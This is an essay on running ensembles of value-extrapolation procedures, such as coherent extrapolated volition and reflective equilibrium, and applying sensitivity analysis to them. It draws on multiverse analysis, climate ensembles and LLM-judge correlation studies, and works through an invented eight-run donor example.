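# Ensembles and sensitivity analysis for value-extrapolation procedures

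## What it means to extrapolate values, and why one procedure may not be enough

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or a group would value if they knew more, had longer to think, or had talked things through with others. Some philosophers use the idea to explain what makes something good for someone. Some AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for very capable AI systems, because people's present wishes contain errors they would not want a powerful machine to act on.

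An extrapolation procedure is a fully specified way of getting from present values to those later ones. Its central part is the idealization rule, which specifies how the reflecting person improves, for example by receiving full information or joining a long discussion. Designers of a procedure face many choice points, where they must pick one of several defensible settings, and different settings may lead to different conclusions. One proposal is therefore to execute many procedures and compare the results. Each execution is a run, and a set of runs with different settings is an ensemble. Sensitivity analysis, a technique from mathematical modelling, then traces differences in the results to particular choice points.

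### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces extrapolation with a small example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has followed Fred's request without really helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

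Yudkowsky lists four ways to say what went wrong when Fred chose box A. Fred would be happier on opening box B, he would regret choosing A, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen B if he had known the diamond was there. All four tests favour box B, so nobody has to choose between them. But they can give different results if the story changes slightly. If a drug would leave Fred perfectly content with an empty box, box A plus the drug passes the tests of happiness and regret, while the other two still favour the diamond.

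In a harder version of the case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might have rejected most of what his people believe. Yudkowsky expects that different possible future Freds would write different programs. Some of Fred's present wishes still apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them. For the rest, the answer depends on the procedure, and not everything called a procedure for extrapolating volition is one. Yudkowsky's joke example is a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

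### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. He called this target coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

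Each condition covers a different kind of case. Knowing more covers the diamond. Thinking faster covers the person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third condition covers Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last condition requires a model of how people influence each other, because nobody grows up in isolation.

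Coherence differs from a majority vote in that a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one among 60%, and preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. The 2004 text also sketches rough measures of how unpredictable a volition is (spread), how self-contradictory it is (muddle), and how remote it is from the present person (distance).

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, lists three core directions for extrapolating an individual: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some gain in self-control. The list does not include growing up together. Whether the modelled people reflect alone or together is therefore a design choice that the two statements of the proposal treat differently.

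Recent work on AI alignment does not fully endorse CEV. *Position* (2026), which proposes a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, objects that CEV has no standard of correctness until someone solves the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

### Idealizing subjectivism and reflective equilibrium

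Extrapolation can also serve as a theory of what value is. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) calls this theory idealizing subjectivism. He defines it as the view that a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would favour it after some idealization.

Idealizing subjectivists hold that things are valuable because an idealized person would value them. They therefore have no independent standard for checking that person's attitudes, as we do when we judge someone's ability to tell the time by comparing their answers with the correct time. On this view, the choice between two extrapolation procedures helps determine what is valuable.

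The theory appeals to people who doubt that values exist "out there" but still think a person can be wrong about them. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Another character, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. Alfred is simply mistaken about a fact, but Harriet's case requires a rule for which of her two desires should take priority.

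LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* counts the older ideas of ideal-adviser theory and reflective equilibrium among the closest relatives of Yudkowsky's version. In ideal-adviser theory, a better-informed version of a person judges what is good for the actual person. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which judgments about cases and general principles fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. Of the two, it comes closer to describing how the reflection might go.

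Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the subject, describes the standard method, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed. A person starts from considered judgments, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either one. The narrow version of the method only tidies the initial judgments. The wide version also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories, and allows a person to change their mind completely. Formal models of the process date back to 2021, according to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026).

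Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, shows how the adjustment works. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, and Giovanni would give up the belief that the cases are morally alike. Someone else who began with the same beliefs could instead give up the belief that buying the suit is acceptable, send the money abroad, and end up with equally consistent views. According to Knight, Rawls granted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of the reflection may affect where it ends.

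### Which idealization?

Carlsmith asks how a designer should pick the procedure. Humans have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions rather than a complete and consistent list of goals that a designer could hold fixed while adding knowledge and intelligence. The procedure is supposed to make this tangle coherent. The designer therefore cannot test a procedure by checking whether it preserved the person's true values, because on this theory those values are whatever a good procedure produces.

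Full information looks like the most neutral idealization rule. It corrects Alfred's mistake about the puppy and leaves no further facts to learn. But the rule still leaves much unspecified.

It leaves open the order of learning. A person who reads the Stoics before living through a great loss may settle on different values from someone who reads them afterwards, even if both end up with the same experiences and facts. Knight cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The study concerns ordinary humans over a short period, so it cannot show that the effect would survive much longer or better-informed reflection. But it does give designers a reason to vary the order and check whether the resulting values change.

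Full information also doesn't determine how much weight intuition should carry against simplicity. Scientists can defend preferring simple theories if simple theories tend to be true. An idealizing subjectivist can't use that defence, because on that view there is no independent moral truth for simple principles to match. One procedure might keep a dozen untidy convictions, while another might drop half of them in favour of a single simple principle.

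Procedures also differ in the form of deliberation. Some writers imagine many copies of a person arguing, trading and voting, while others imagine a parliament of delegates for rival moral views. Both need rules about who may speak, how votes count and when the debate stops, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify the best rules without already relying on values.

He gives an example that combines several of these difficulties. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that the novel would convert you too. Should your idealized self read it? The book could be seen as a kind of brainwashing or as opening up a more compelling way to live. After reading it you would take the second view, but the book would have produced that approval.

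The obvious tests do not settle the case. A designer could exclude any influence that would work regardless of its content, such as a speaker who can persuade anyone of anything. The novel passes that test because it persuades through its content. But the test would count against attachment to a home town, since people would have grown just as attached to a different town, and most people regard such attachment as a perfectly good way to acquire a value. A rule of full information seems to require reading the novel, but it does not specify whether to read it early or late, or what to read alongside it. Two runs could differ only in how they handle this novel and end with an altruist and an egoist, neither of whom has made a factual or logical mistake.

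The designer could let the person decide, but people as they are now have conflicting views about how they should reflect, and some would choose to end inquiry early. Asking the idealized person instead is circular, because finding out what that person thinks requires a procedure. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in 2004 and proposed starting from the present self, asking which definition of wisdom that self would choose with more knowledge and thought, and repeating the question from there. This gives the process a starting point, but the result may still depend on the first step.

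Constructivists, who hold that moral truths are whatever a correct procedure of reasoning produces, face the same problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas each defend a version of constructivism but disagree radically about what the procedure produces. Behavioral data cannot show which of them is right.

### Surveying the space of procedures

Reasonable procedures may still converge, meaning that different procedures or starting points reach the same or compatible conclusions. Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might agree in the long run. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more doubtful, and compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close together, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction has put them far apart.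 On this argument, people may agree about morality today because they have done so little moral reflection. The analogy assumes that reflection takes people in directions that are at least partly random. If good arguments lead people towards the same conclusions, more reflection would bring them closer together.

Yudkowsky's 2004 text on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already contains the idea of comparing procedures. He called the starting procedure an initial dynamic, and he expected its work to include finding out which procedure humanity would prefer to use instead. The AI could adopt that procedure and repeat the process until the answer was the procedure already in use. He thought that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different self-consistent endpoints or to essentially the same one. A CEV system might therefore survey the space of initial and final procedures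 to see whether one clearly stood out, and might extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of that space.

He was relaxed about the possibility that several endpoints would remain. If each was satisfactory and optimal by its own criterion, his response was "okay. Whatever", so long as humanity ended up in a nice place to live. He conceded that the programmers' choices might shape the whole human future, but said that a bird chirping outside their window might do so too.

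That attitude is reasonable if all the endpoints are good places to live, but the endpoints' own criteria cannot establish this. As Carlsmith observes, a procedure can easily produce someone who endorses it, and a thorough brainwashing might leave its victim grateful. The check therefore has to come from outside. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he had not decided whether the design would need one.

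He was much stricter about searching for a welcome answer. In his view, programmers who go through satisfactory solutions until they find one they like are gerrymandering, and he would allow them about three tries. He did accept a small search over plausible definitions of what humanity "wants", if it looked only for coherence, stopped at a good enough answer and did not manufacture agreement. His sample rule varied how far to extrapolate and which of two orders of evaluation to use. That is already an ensemble with two choice points, but he meant to stop at the first coherent result rather than keep every run and compare them, as a sensitivity analysis does.

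A much larger comparison may become practical. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of reflection processes with different starting points and methods, each simulating millions of years of thought.

### Three separate questions

An ensemble raises three questions that are easy to confuse: how much the results vary, why they vary, and what to do about the variation.

In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper with enough computing power could predict what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. But the prediction might vary wildly depending on how the helper explains this. If so, Arbital suggests, the helper could use something simpler, such as the topping the person would pick if offered all three at once.

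Suppose the helper tries twenty explanations. Counting how many lead to each topping shows how much the results vary. Comparing the explanations may show why. For instance, the result may usually be whichever topping the helper mentions last. The helper still has to decide what to serve. The variation might mean that there is no fact about which topping this person really prefers, a degree of indeterminacy that Carlsmith is inclined to tolerate. It might also mean that most of the explanations were bad. Falling back on a simpler rule makes sense if the explanations differ only in wording that ought not to matter. But if half of them had mentioned that the mushrooms were spoiled, the helper would have reason to trust that half, even if the results varied just as much.

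## Building an ensemble: which procedures to include and how to vary them

The helper in the pizza example varied only the explanation. A procedure for extrapolating the values of a person or a population has many more settings. The designer of an ensemble has to decide which settings to vary, which options to try for each, and which combinations to run. Climate scientists and psychologists face similar decisions with their models and analyses, and some of their methods carry over.

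### Choice points

The table lists seven choice points, with settings that a reasonable designer might defend. Other designers would add more.

| Choice point | Defensible settings |
|---|---|
| Whose values | One person; all living adults; all living people, including infants |
| Starting judgments | Everything the person now believes; only their considered judgments |
| Prior | Faithful to intuitions; favours simple principles |
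| Wording | Harms avoided; benefits created |
| Order of arguments | One fixed order; a random order; an order the person picks |
| Idealization rule | Full information; more time to think; group discussion |
| Stopping rule | After a fixed period; when views stop changing; when the present person would no longer readily agree |

Deciding whose values to extrapolate already involves a moral judgment. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old infant may have no wish to become an ordinary adult. Extrapolating each individual separately might turn the infant into something very unlike a grown human, but if everyone is extrapolated together, the wishes of parents and other adults can keep the infant developing toward ordinary adulthood. He preferred to start with everyone together, and would have let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees.

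The prior is the weight that different kinds of moral view receive before reflection starts. It can favour intuitions by giving less weight to views that reject firm judgments about cases, or favour simple principles by giving less weight to views with a long list of exceptions.

A designer could base the stopping rule on Yudkowsky's measure of distance. At a short distance, the present person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people helping their friends should stop at a short distance, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. His own treatment of Fred's wish to kill Steve extends to a medium distance.

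### An example with eight runs

Suppose a donor wants to know which one of three options she would fund after reflection. Option A helps people alive now, option B helps distant future generations, and option C is a reserve that keeps the choice open. The designer of the extrapolation procedure varies three choice points, each with two settings: the prior (faithful to intuitions or favouring simple principles), the framing (harms avoided or benefits created) and the idealization rule (solitary or group reflection). At the end of each run, the reflecting donor scores the options from 0 to 10. The scores in this example are invented.

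| Run | Prior | Framing | Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intuitions | Harms | Solitary | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | C |
| 2 | Intuitions | Harms | Group | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | C |
| 3 | Intuitions | Benefits | Solitary | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | B |
| 4 | Intuitions | Benefits | Group | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | C |
| 5 | Simple principles | Harms | Solitary | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | C |
| 6 | Simple principles | Harms | Group | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | B |
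| 7 | Simple principles | Benefits | Solitary | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | B |
| 8 | Simple principles | Benefits | Group | 3 | 10 | 4.5 | B |

The donor's scores for A and C never change. B comes first in four runs and C in the other four. The example assumes that a 6 in one run means the same as a 6 in another.

### Which combinations to run

The eight runs cover every combination of settings, which makes this a full factorial design. The number of runs in such a design grows quickly as choice points are added, and the seven in the first table give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 combinations. If a run involves any randomness, the designer also needs repeats with identical settings to avoid mistaking random variation for the effect of a setting.

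Some combinations make no sense. For example, a procedure cannot both give someone full information and stop when their present self would no longer readily agree, if that happens before they have learned all the facts. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to comparing many analyses of the same data, advises researchers to judge whole combinations as well as single settings, and to record why they exclude any.

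The designer could use fewer runs by changing one setting at a time from a starting run. Starting from run 1, they would need only runs 2, 3 and 5. But they would then miss the prior's effect under group reflection, where changing it raises B's score from 0 in run 2 to 8 in run 6. The prior would look irrelevant, because the same change leaves B's score at 4 in runs 1 and 5.

The designer could instead run a balanced half of the table, such as runs 1, 4, 6 and 7, in which each setting appears twice, but this can mislead too. In these four runs B averages 6 under the harms framing and 4 under the benefits framing, so the benefits framing seems to lower B's score. Yet in the full table, switching from harms to benefits always raises B's score by 2 points when the other settings stay the same. The half-sized design misleads because it pairs group reflection with the harms framing only under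 the simple prior, where B scores 8, and with the benefits framing only under the intuitive prior, where B scores 2. Small designs work well when each setting's effect doesn't depend on the other settings, but a designer rarely knows beforehand whether that is so.

Short and colleagues describe machine-learning methods for very large sets, which use the results from a sample of the combinations to predict the rest. Those predictions need checking against some real runs.

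With more than a few arguments, there are too many possible orders to test them all, so the ensemble has to use a sample. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, gave language models a list of ten schools of psychotherapy and asked them to interpret a patient's case through whichever school seemed most informative. They used ten orders, arranged in a Latin square so that each school appeared once in every position. Each model worked through each order three times, for thirty runs per case.

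### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In a multiverse analysis, psychologists run every reasonable combination of data-processing choices to find out how much a finding depends on them. The psychologists who introduced the term in 2016 reanalyzed a study that had linked women's religiosity to their fertility and relationship status. The data left several choices open, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. There were 180 combinations, of which 120 were internally consistent. The published analysis had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 7 of the 120 analyses found one.

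In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method. They include only analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then display all the results in one graph. The graph usually sorts the results from lowest to highest and lists under each one the settings that produced it. For the donor's scores for B, the curve would begin with runs 2 and 4 and end with runs 6 and 8. All four use group reflection, so a reader would quickly see that it pushes B's score to both extremes.

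Designers of extrapolation procedures can use Short and colleagues' distinction between defensible and equivalent analyses. An analysis is defensible if a researcher could justify it on its own. Two analyses are equivalent if they are interchangeable by some stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. For example, researchers might score a behavioural test by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for bias in how people respond. Both are common, but they are not equivalent by that criterion, because the first measures overall accuracy and the second measures sensitivity.

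Solitary and group reflection may differ in the same way. A donor who reflects alone is working out what she wants, but in a group she may be working out what everyone can accept. If so, runs 1 and 2 measure different things, and the designer should keep them in separate ensembles. If the discussion only helps the donor catch her own mistakes, both runs belong in the same ensemble. The designer has to decide which is the case before interpreting the gap between the runs.

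Short and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their list of analyses before computing any results, since someone who has seen the results can leave out the unwelcome ones. An ensemble designer may be tempted to do the same, which is close to what Yudkowsky called gerrymandering. Short and colleagues also warn against reading frequencies as probabilities. B comes first in half of the donor's runs, but this does not mean B has a 50% chance of being the right choice, because the share depends on which settings the designer listed.

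Some of the statistics do not carry over to value extrapolation. A specification-curve analysis can end with a test of whether the results as a whole are more extreme than they would be if there were no effect. Statisticians know how samples of data behave when there is no effect, but moral conclusions have no comparable baseline. Statisticians can also check an analysis on simulated data with an effect they chose. The closest equivalent for value extrapolation is an easy case with an agreed answer. A procedure that left Fred wanting the empty box would be bad, but many procedures would give him the diamond and still give different answers about future generations.

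### Climate ensembles

Psychologists can usually design the set of analyses they want, but climate scientists mostly have to use existing models, which have a shared history. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, point out that modelling groups had exchanged methods and results for years, so nobody should treat their models as independent random samples. The groups had also tuned the models to match the past climate, so a good match with the past is weak evidence about the future. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), scientists have not been able to identify a single best model from the historical record.

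The choice of models can change the forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the probability of more than 2°C of warming above the preindustrial level as 0.72 with 13 selected models and 0.85 with all 24 models that had the required data. Some of the added models were variants of those in the smaller set. One remedy, used in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017), is to choose a more independent subset in advance, based on which components the models share. This loses some information but stops a large family of similar models from dominating the result. An extrapolation ensemble with five versions of the simple prior and one of the intuitive prior needs similar pruning.

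Jewson and Hawkins worked out how much a set of similar models understates uncertainty. If every pair of models has correlation r, the estimated variance should be 1/(1 − r) times the usual figure. A correlation of 0.5 doubles it, and 0.75 quadruples it. They applied this to 15 models of future temperatures in the UK, but had to assume values for r because they had no way to measure it. They suggested estimating r by tuning each model only on data up to, say, 1980 and comparing its later forecasts with what happened.

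Nobody can do this for values. The donor could wait thirty years and see what she then prefers, but her older self would be only one more run, shaped by the books and events she happened to encounter. More fundamentally, climate models all approximate the same climate, so the distance between a forecast and the outcome is an error, whereas for an idealizing subjectivist the runs don't approximate any separate target.

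An ensemble of existing language models resembles the climate case more than the psychological one. The models differ in training data, size and many other ways at once, so it is hard to trace a difference in their conclusions to any single choice. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that the choice of model writing an interpretation mattered, but that model family and size only partly explained the pattern. The model that stood out most from the others also changed with the make-up of the panel. Such an ensemble can still produce conclusions the designer did not expect, but to find out what a particular choice does, the designer needs runs that differ only in that choice.

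### The effective number of runs

Twenty runs may contain much less information than the number suggests. Suppose each of n runs gives a result with variance v, and each pair of results has correlation r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent runs would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 20 runs have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 20/10.5, or about 1.9, uncorrelated runs. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand runs count as slightly less than two.

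*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in a panel of language models used as judges. Nine models from seven families classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main data set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and any five of them to about 2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases.

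Better models may have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent models, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

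It is less clear which other kinds of variety help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), which suggests that adding a new family improves an ensemble more than adding a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in only one of two data sets, so a designer who adds a new model family should measure the gain before relying on it.

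All these figures are correlations between errors, so the researchers needed an answer key. Without one, a designer can see that two runs agree but not whether they share a flaw or both followed a good argument, which affects whether their agreement is evidence. Vega-Barbas and colleagues compared the meanings of the texts to estimate how many were distinct, which requires no key. Sixteen models produced an average of 1.69 distinct interpretations of each case, hardly more than the 1.43 from running one model repeatedly. This figure measures the variety of the answers, not their quality, and two very different answers may both be bad.

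A designed ensemble can be useful even if its effective number is low. Runs 1 and 2 of the donor's example share two of their three settings, which lets the designer see the effect of group reflection. The overlap becomes a problem when someone counts the runs as independent evidence.

### Choosing the ensemble is a choice about values

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to decide which procedures are admissible, meaning good enough to include, and that this decision may determine the result. A designer who thinks moral theories should respect common sense might admit only the intuitive prior, which leaves runs 1 to 4, and C wins three of them. A designer who distrusts common sense might admit only the simple prior, which leaves runs 5 to 8, and B wins three of them. Neither could point to a mistake the other has made. A designer could also bias the result less openly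 by admitting both priors but including several slight variants of the one they prefer.

Defenders of ensembles can answer that a single procedure involves the same choices but hides them. A reader who sees all eight runs, rather than only run 8, learns that the conclusion that the donor would strongly favour future generations depends partly on the prior, and can argue about the prior directly. This advantage covers only the choices that the designer thought of varying. An ensemble can also give false reassurance, because readers may take "seven out of eight procedures agree" for a survey result even if one person wrote all eight.

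The designer could also vary the admission rule, and report one set of results for a strict rule and another for a lenient one. This would show how leaving out a prior affects the results. But someone still has to choose which admission rules to compare, and the same objection applies to that choice, and to any rule for making it, with no natural stopping point.

### Letting the person decide

Carlsmith considers letting the person decide, either by their present attitudes or by their idealized ones.

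Suppose the donor says today that she trusts solitary reflection and simple principles. This leaves both run 5 and run 7, because she has no opinion about framing. C wins one and B wins the other. The opinions she does have may also be unstable. Carlsmith imagines someone whose choice of procedure depends on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or which books they have read.

He also asks why her opinions about methods should outrank her other opinions. The donor may care more about people alive now than about simplicity. If her favourite procedure would make her abandon those people, she could reasonably conclude that the procedure is flawed. A rule that treats her present attitudes to methods as final would not allow this. We could let her adjust her methods and her other values to each other, but that is reflective equilibrium at a higher level, with its own prior and stopping rule.

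Relying on her idealized attitudes brings back the circularity already described. One way to break the circle is to use a self-endorsement test, which admits a procedure if the person who comes out of it would choose it. But even brainwashing can pass this test, as the case of the grateful victim showed. Someone who ends run 8 wanting to help future generations will notice that the procedure led her to that goal and count this in its favour, and someone who ends run 2 wanting the reserve can approve of run 2 for the same reason.

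Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the donor comes out of group reflection convinced that the group wore her down, the designer has good reason to doubt that run. But all eight procedures might pass, in which case the test would exclude none of them.

Adding more checks does not solve the problem, because wherever the checking stops, one more check might have found a mistake. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of supervisors.

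He separates this from the more modest question of whether a person would be happy to defer to a process over their current self. An ensemble designer could use that as the standard for admission. The donor would only have to say which procedures she would trust more than a decision made today without further thought, not which one is ideal. This standard still relies on her present attitudes, and it might admit all eight runs. But it would exclude brainwashing, which most people would reject in advance even if they knew they would approve of it afterwards.

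### Procedures that rewrite themselves

Another way to deal with the regress is Yudkowsky's plan to let an initial procedure work out its own replacement. The designer then does not need a list of admissible procedures, and the first procedure need not be ideal, as long as it can answer very complex questions and does not block later improvements.

The second condition rules out some attractive starting points. Yudkowsky argues against beginning with a separate extrapolation for each individual. A collective procedure could later give everyone their own extrapolation, but separate procedures could not revise the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Similarly, he gave up the idea of building compromise into the choice of basic rules, because people who wanted to remove that requirement would have to compromise over removing it.

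A procedure that rewrites itself might arrive at a method no designer had thought of, whereas an ensemble covers only the settings someone listed. But running a self-rewriting procedure from one starting point shows only where that starting point leads. Suppose that, in the donor's example, every procedure with the intuitive prior eventually replaces itself with the procedure of run 1, every procedure with the simple prior eventually replaces itself with that of run 8, and both final procedures are stable. A designer who starts with run 2 ends up recommending the reserve and never learns that starting with run 6 would have sent the money to future generations.

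The designer can combine the two plans by treating the initial procedure as one more choice point and letting all eight procedures rewrite themselves. In this case, they would end at two different results. Yudkowsky included a safeguard for results that are too unpredictable or self-contradictory, under which the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. That safeguard would not trigger here, because each starting point leads predictably to a clear answer, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the answers.

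## Measuring how far conclusions vary and which choices cause it

Yudkowsky wanted his system to stop and ask for help when its results became too unpredictable or self-contradictory, which requires a way to measure both. His 2004 text names three relevant quantities: spread, muddle and distance. He called these quantities ad hoc, gave no formulas for them and expected to replace them later.

### Spread, muddle and distance

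Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want after extrapolation. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on a truly random event, a fact nobody knows yet, or a calculation too long to finish. To measure spread, a designer must be able to repeat the procedure and must decide which of these may change between runs. Looking up the unknown fact beforehand would remove part of the spread. Spread describes a single procedure, so it does not capture disagreement between two procedures that are each predictable.

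Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled about bananas if they would not want one after getting it, but would complain if they did not get it. A single prediction of their choice would not reveal this, so the designer has to extrapolate the person once for each outcome and check whether they are content with it. Circular preferences, like the ones about pizza toppings, are another form of muddle. The designer could measure it by counting how many pairwise preferences the person would have to reverse to get a consistent ranking, which is one in the pizza case. Muddle is separate from disagreement between runs, because every run could produce the same circle.

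Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the present person, and how firm the steps towards it were. Measuring it requires a record of the person's starting judgments. The designer could count how many of these changed, much as simulations of reflective equilibrium compare final judgments with initial ones. Or they could explain the conclusion to the actual person in stages and record how much explanation the person needs before agreeing. These methods may give different answers, because a person can readily change dozens of judgments after learning one surprising fact but may argue for years before giving up a single conviction.

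Yudkowsky wanted all three quantities to weaken the case for an action faster than the case against one. Suppose our very remote future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. A designer applying this rule would need a strict numerical threshold for acting and a looser one for preventing, but Yudkowsky didn't propose values for them.

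### Measures for verdicts, rankings and scores

If each run ends in a verdict, such as "fund B", the simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer. In the example of the donor's eight runs, B and C each come first in four, so the share is 50%. This figure does not show how the remaining runs divide, but entropy does:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of runs that give a particular answer, and the sum covers every answer that occurs. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of possible answers gives the normalized entropy, which is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they split evenly over all the possible answers. For the donor it is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

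*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used normalized entropy to measure how much each of four language models varied in its judgments when asked about the same moral scenario repeatedly. DeepSeek averaged 0.157 before any changes to the scenarios. Different models agreed on 71% of scenarios on average. Some of that agreement could be chance. For example, two judges who each approve a random 80% of cases will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of models had kappas between 0.32 and 0.62. Kappa can only be calculated over many cases, so it cannot be used for a single decision like the donor's.

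To compare two rankings, a designer can use Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of pairs of options that the rankings put in the same order, minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Run 2 ranks the options C, A, B, and run 8 ranks them B, C, A. The two runs agree only that C is better than A, so their tau is 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33. The average over all 28 pairs of runs is 0.33. Every run ranks C above A, which is useful to know but can't be seen from the average.

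The distance between two rankings can be measured by counting the pairs of items they put in opposite orders. Kemeny proposed this measure in 1959, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings. The handbook uses a different measure, the average number of places that countries move from a reference ranking. This average is easier to explain, but it depends on which ranking serves as the reference.

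The usual measure of how much scores vary is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. B has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, so its scores typically lie about 3 points from the mean. Variance makes sense only if a score of 6 means the same thing in every run. Rankings and verdicts don't require that assumption, but they don't record the margins.

Regret is decision theorists' term for the loss from a mistaken choice, which none of these measures shows. Suppose the donor follows run 2 and funds C, but run 8 used the better procedure. By run 8's scores, she gives up 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 points. If she follows run 8 when run 2 was better, she gives up 4.5 points. For runs 1 and 3, the corresponding losses are only 1.5 and 0.5 points. Some decision rules aim to keep regret small. The calculation assumes that one of the runs is better than the others, which an idealizing subjectivist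 may deny.

### Wide variation can be harmless

B's variance matters to the donor because B beats C in some runs and loses to it in others. Suppose instead that B scored 5 in four runs and 10 in the other four, while A and C still scored 3 and 4.5. The variance would still be 6.25, but B would rank first in every run, and the donor could fund it without settling any of the choice points.

Entropy can also be high when variance is low. If B scored 4.4 in half the runs and 4.6 in the other half, its variance would be only 0.01, but the runs would still split evenly between B and C, giving the same entropy as in the original example. The donor would lose at most 0.1 points by following the wrong run, so they could choose either option. A designer who reported only the entropy would therefore raise a false alarm here, as would one who reported only the variance in the first case.

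Agreement on an act applies only to the options that the runs compared. If the donor had a new option that scored 7 in every run, it would matter again whether B scores 5 or 10. It would also matter if she used B's score to decide how much to give.

### Sobol indices step by step

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to that uncertainty. They recommend doing both, starting with uncertainty analysis.

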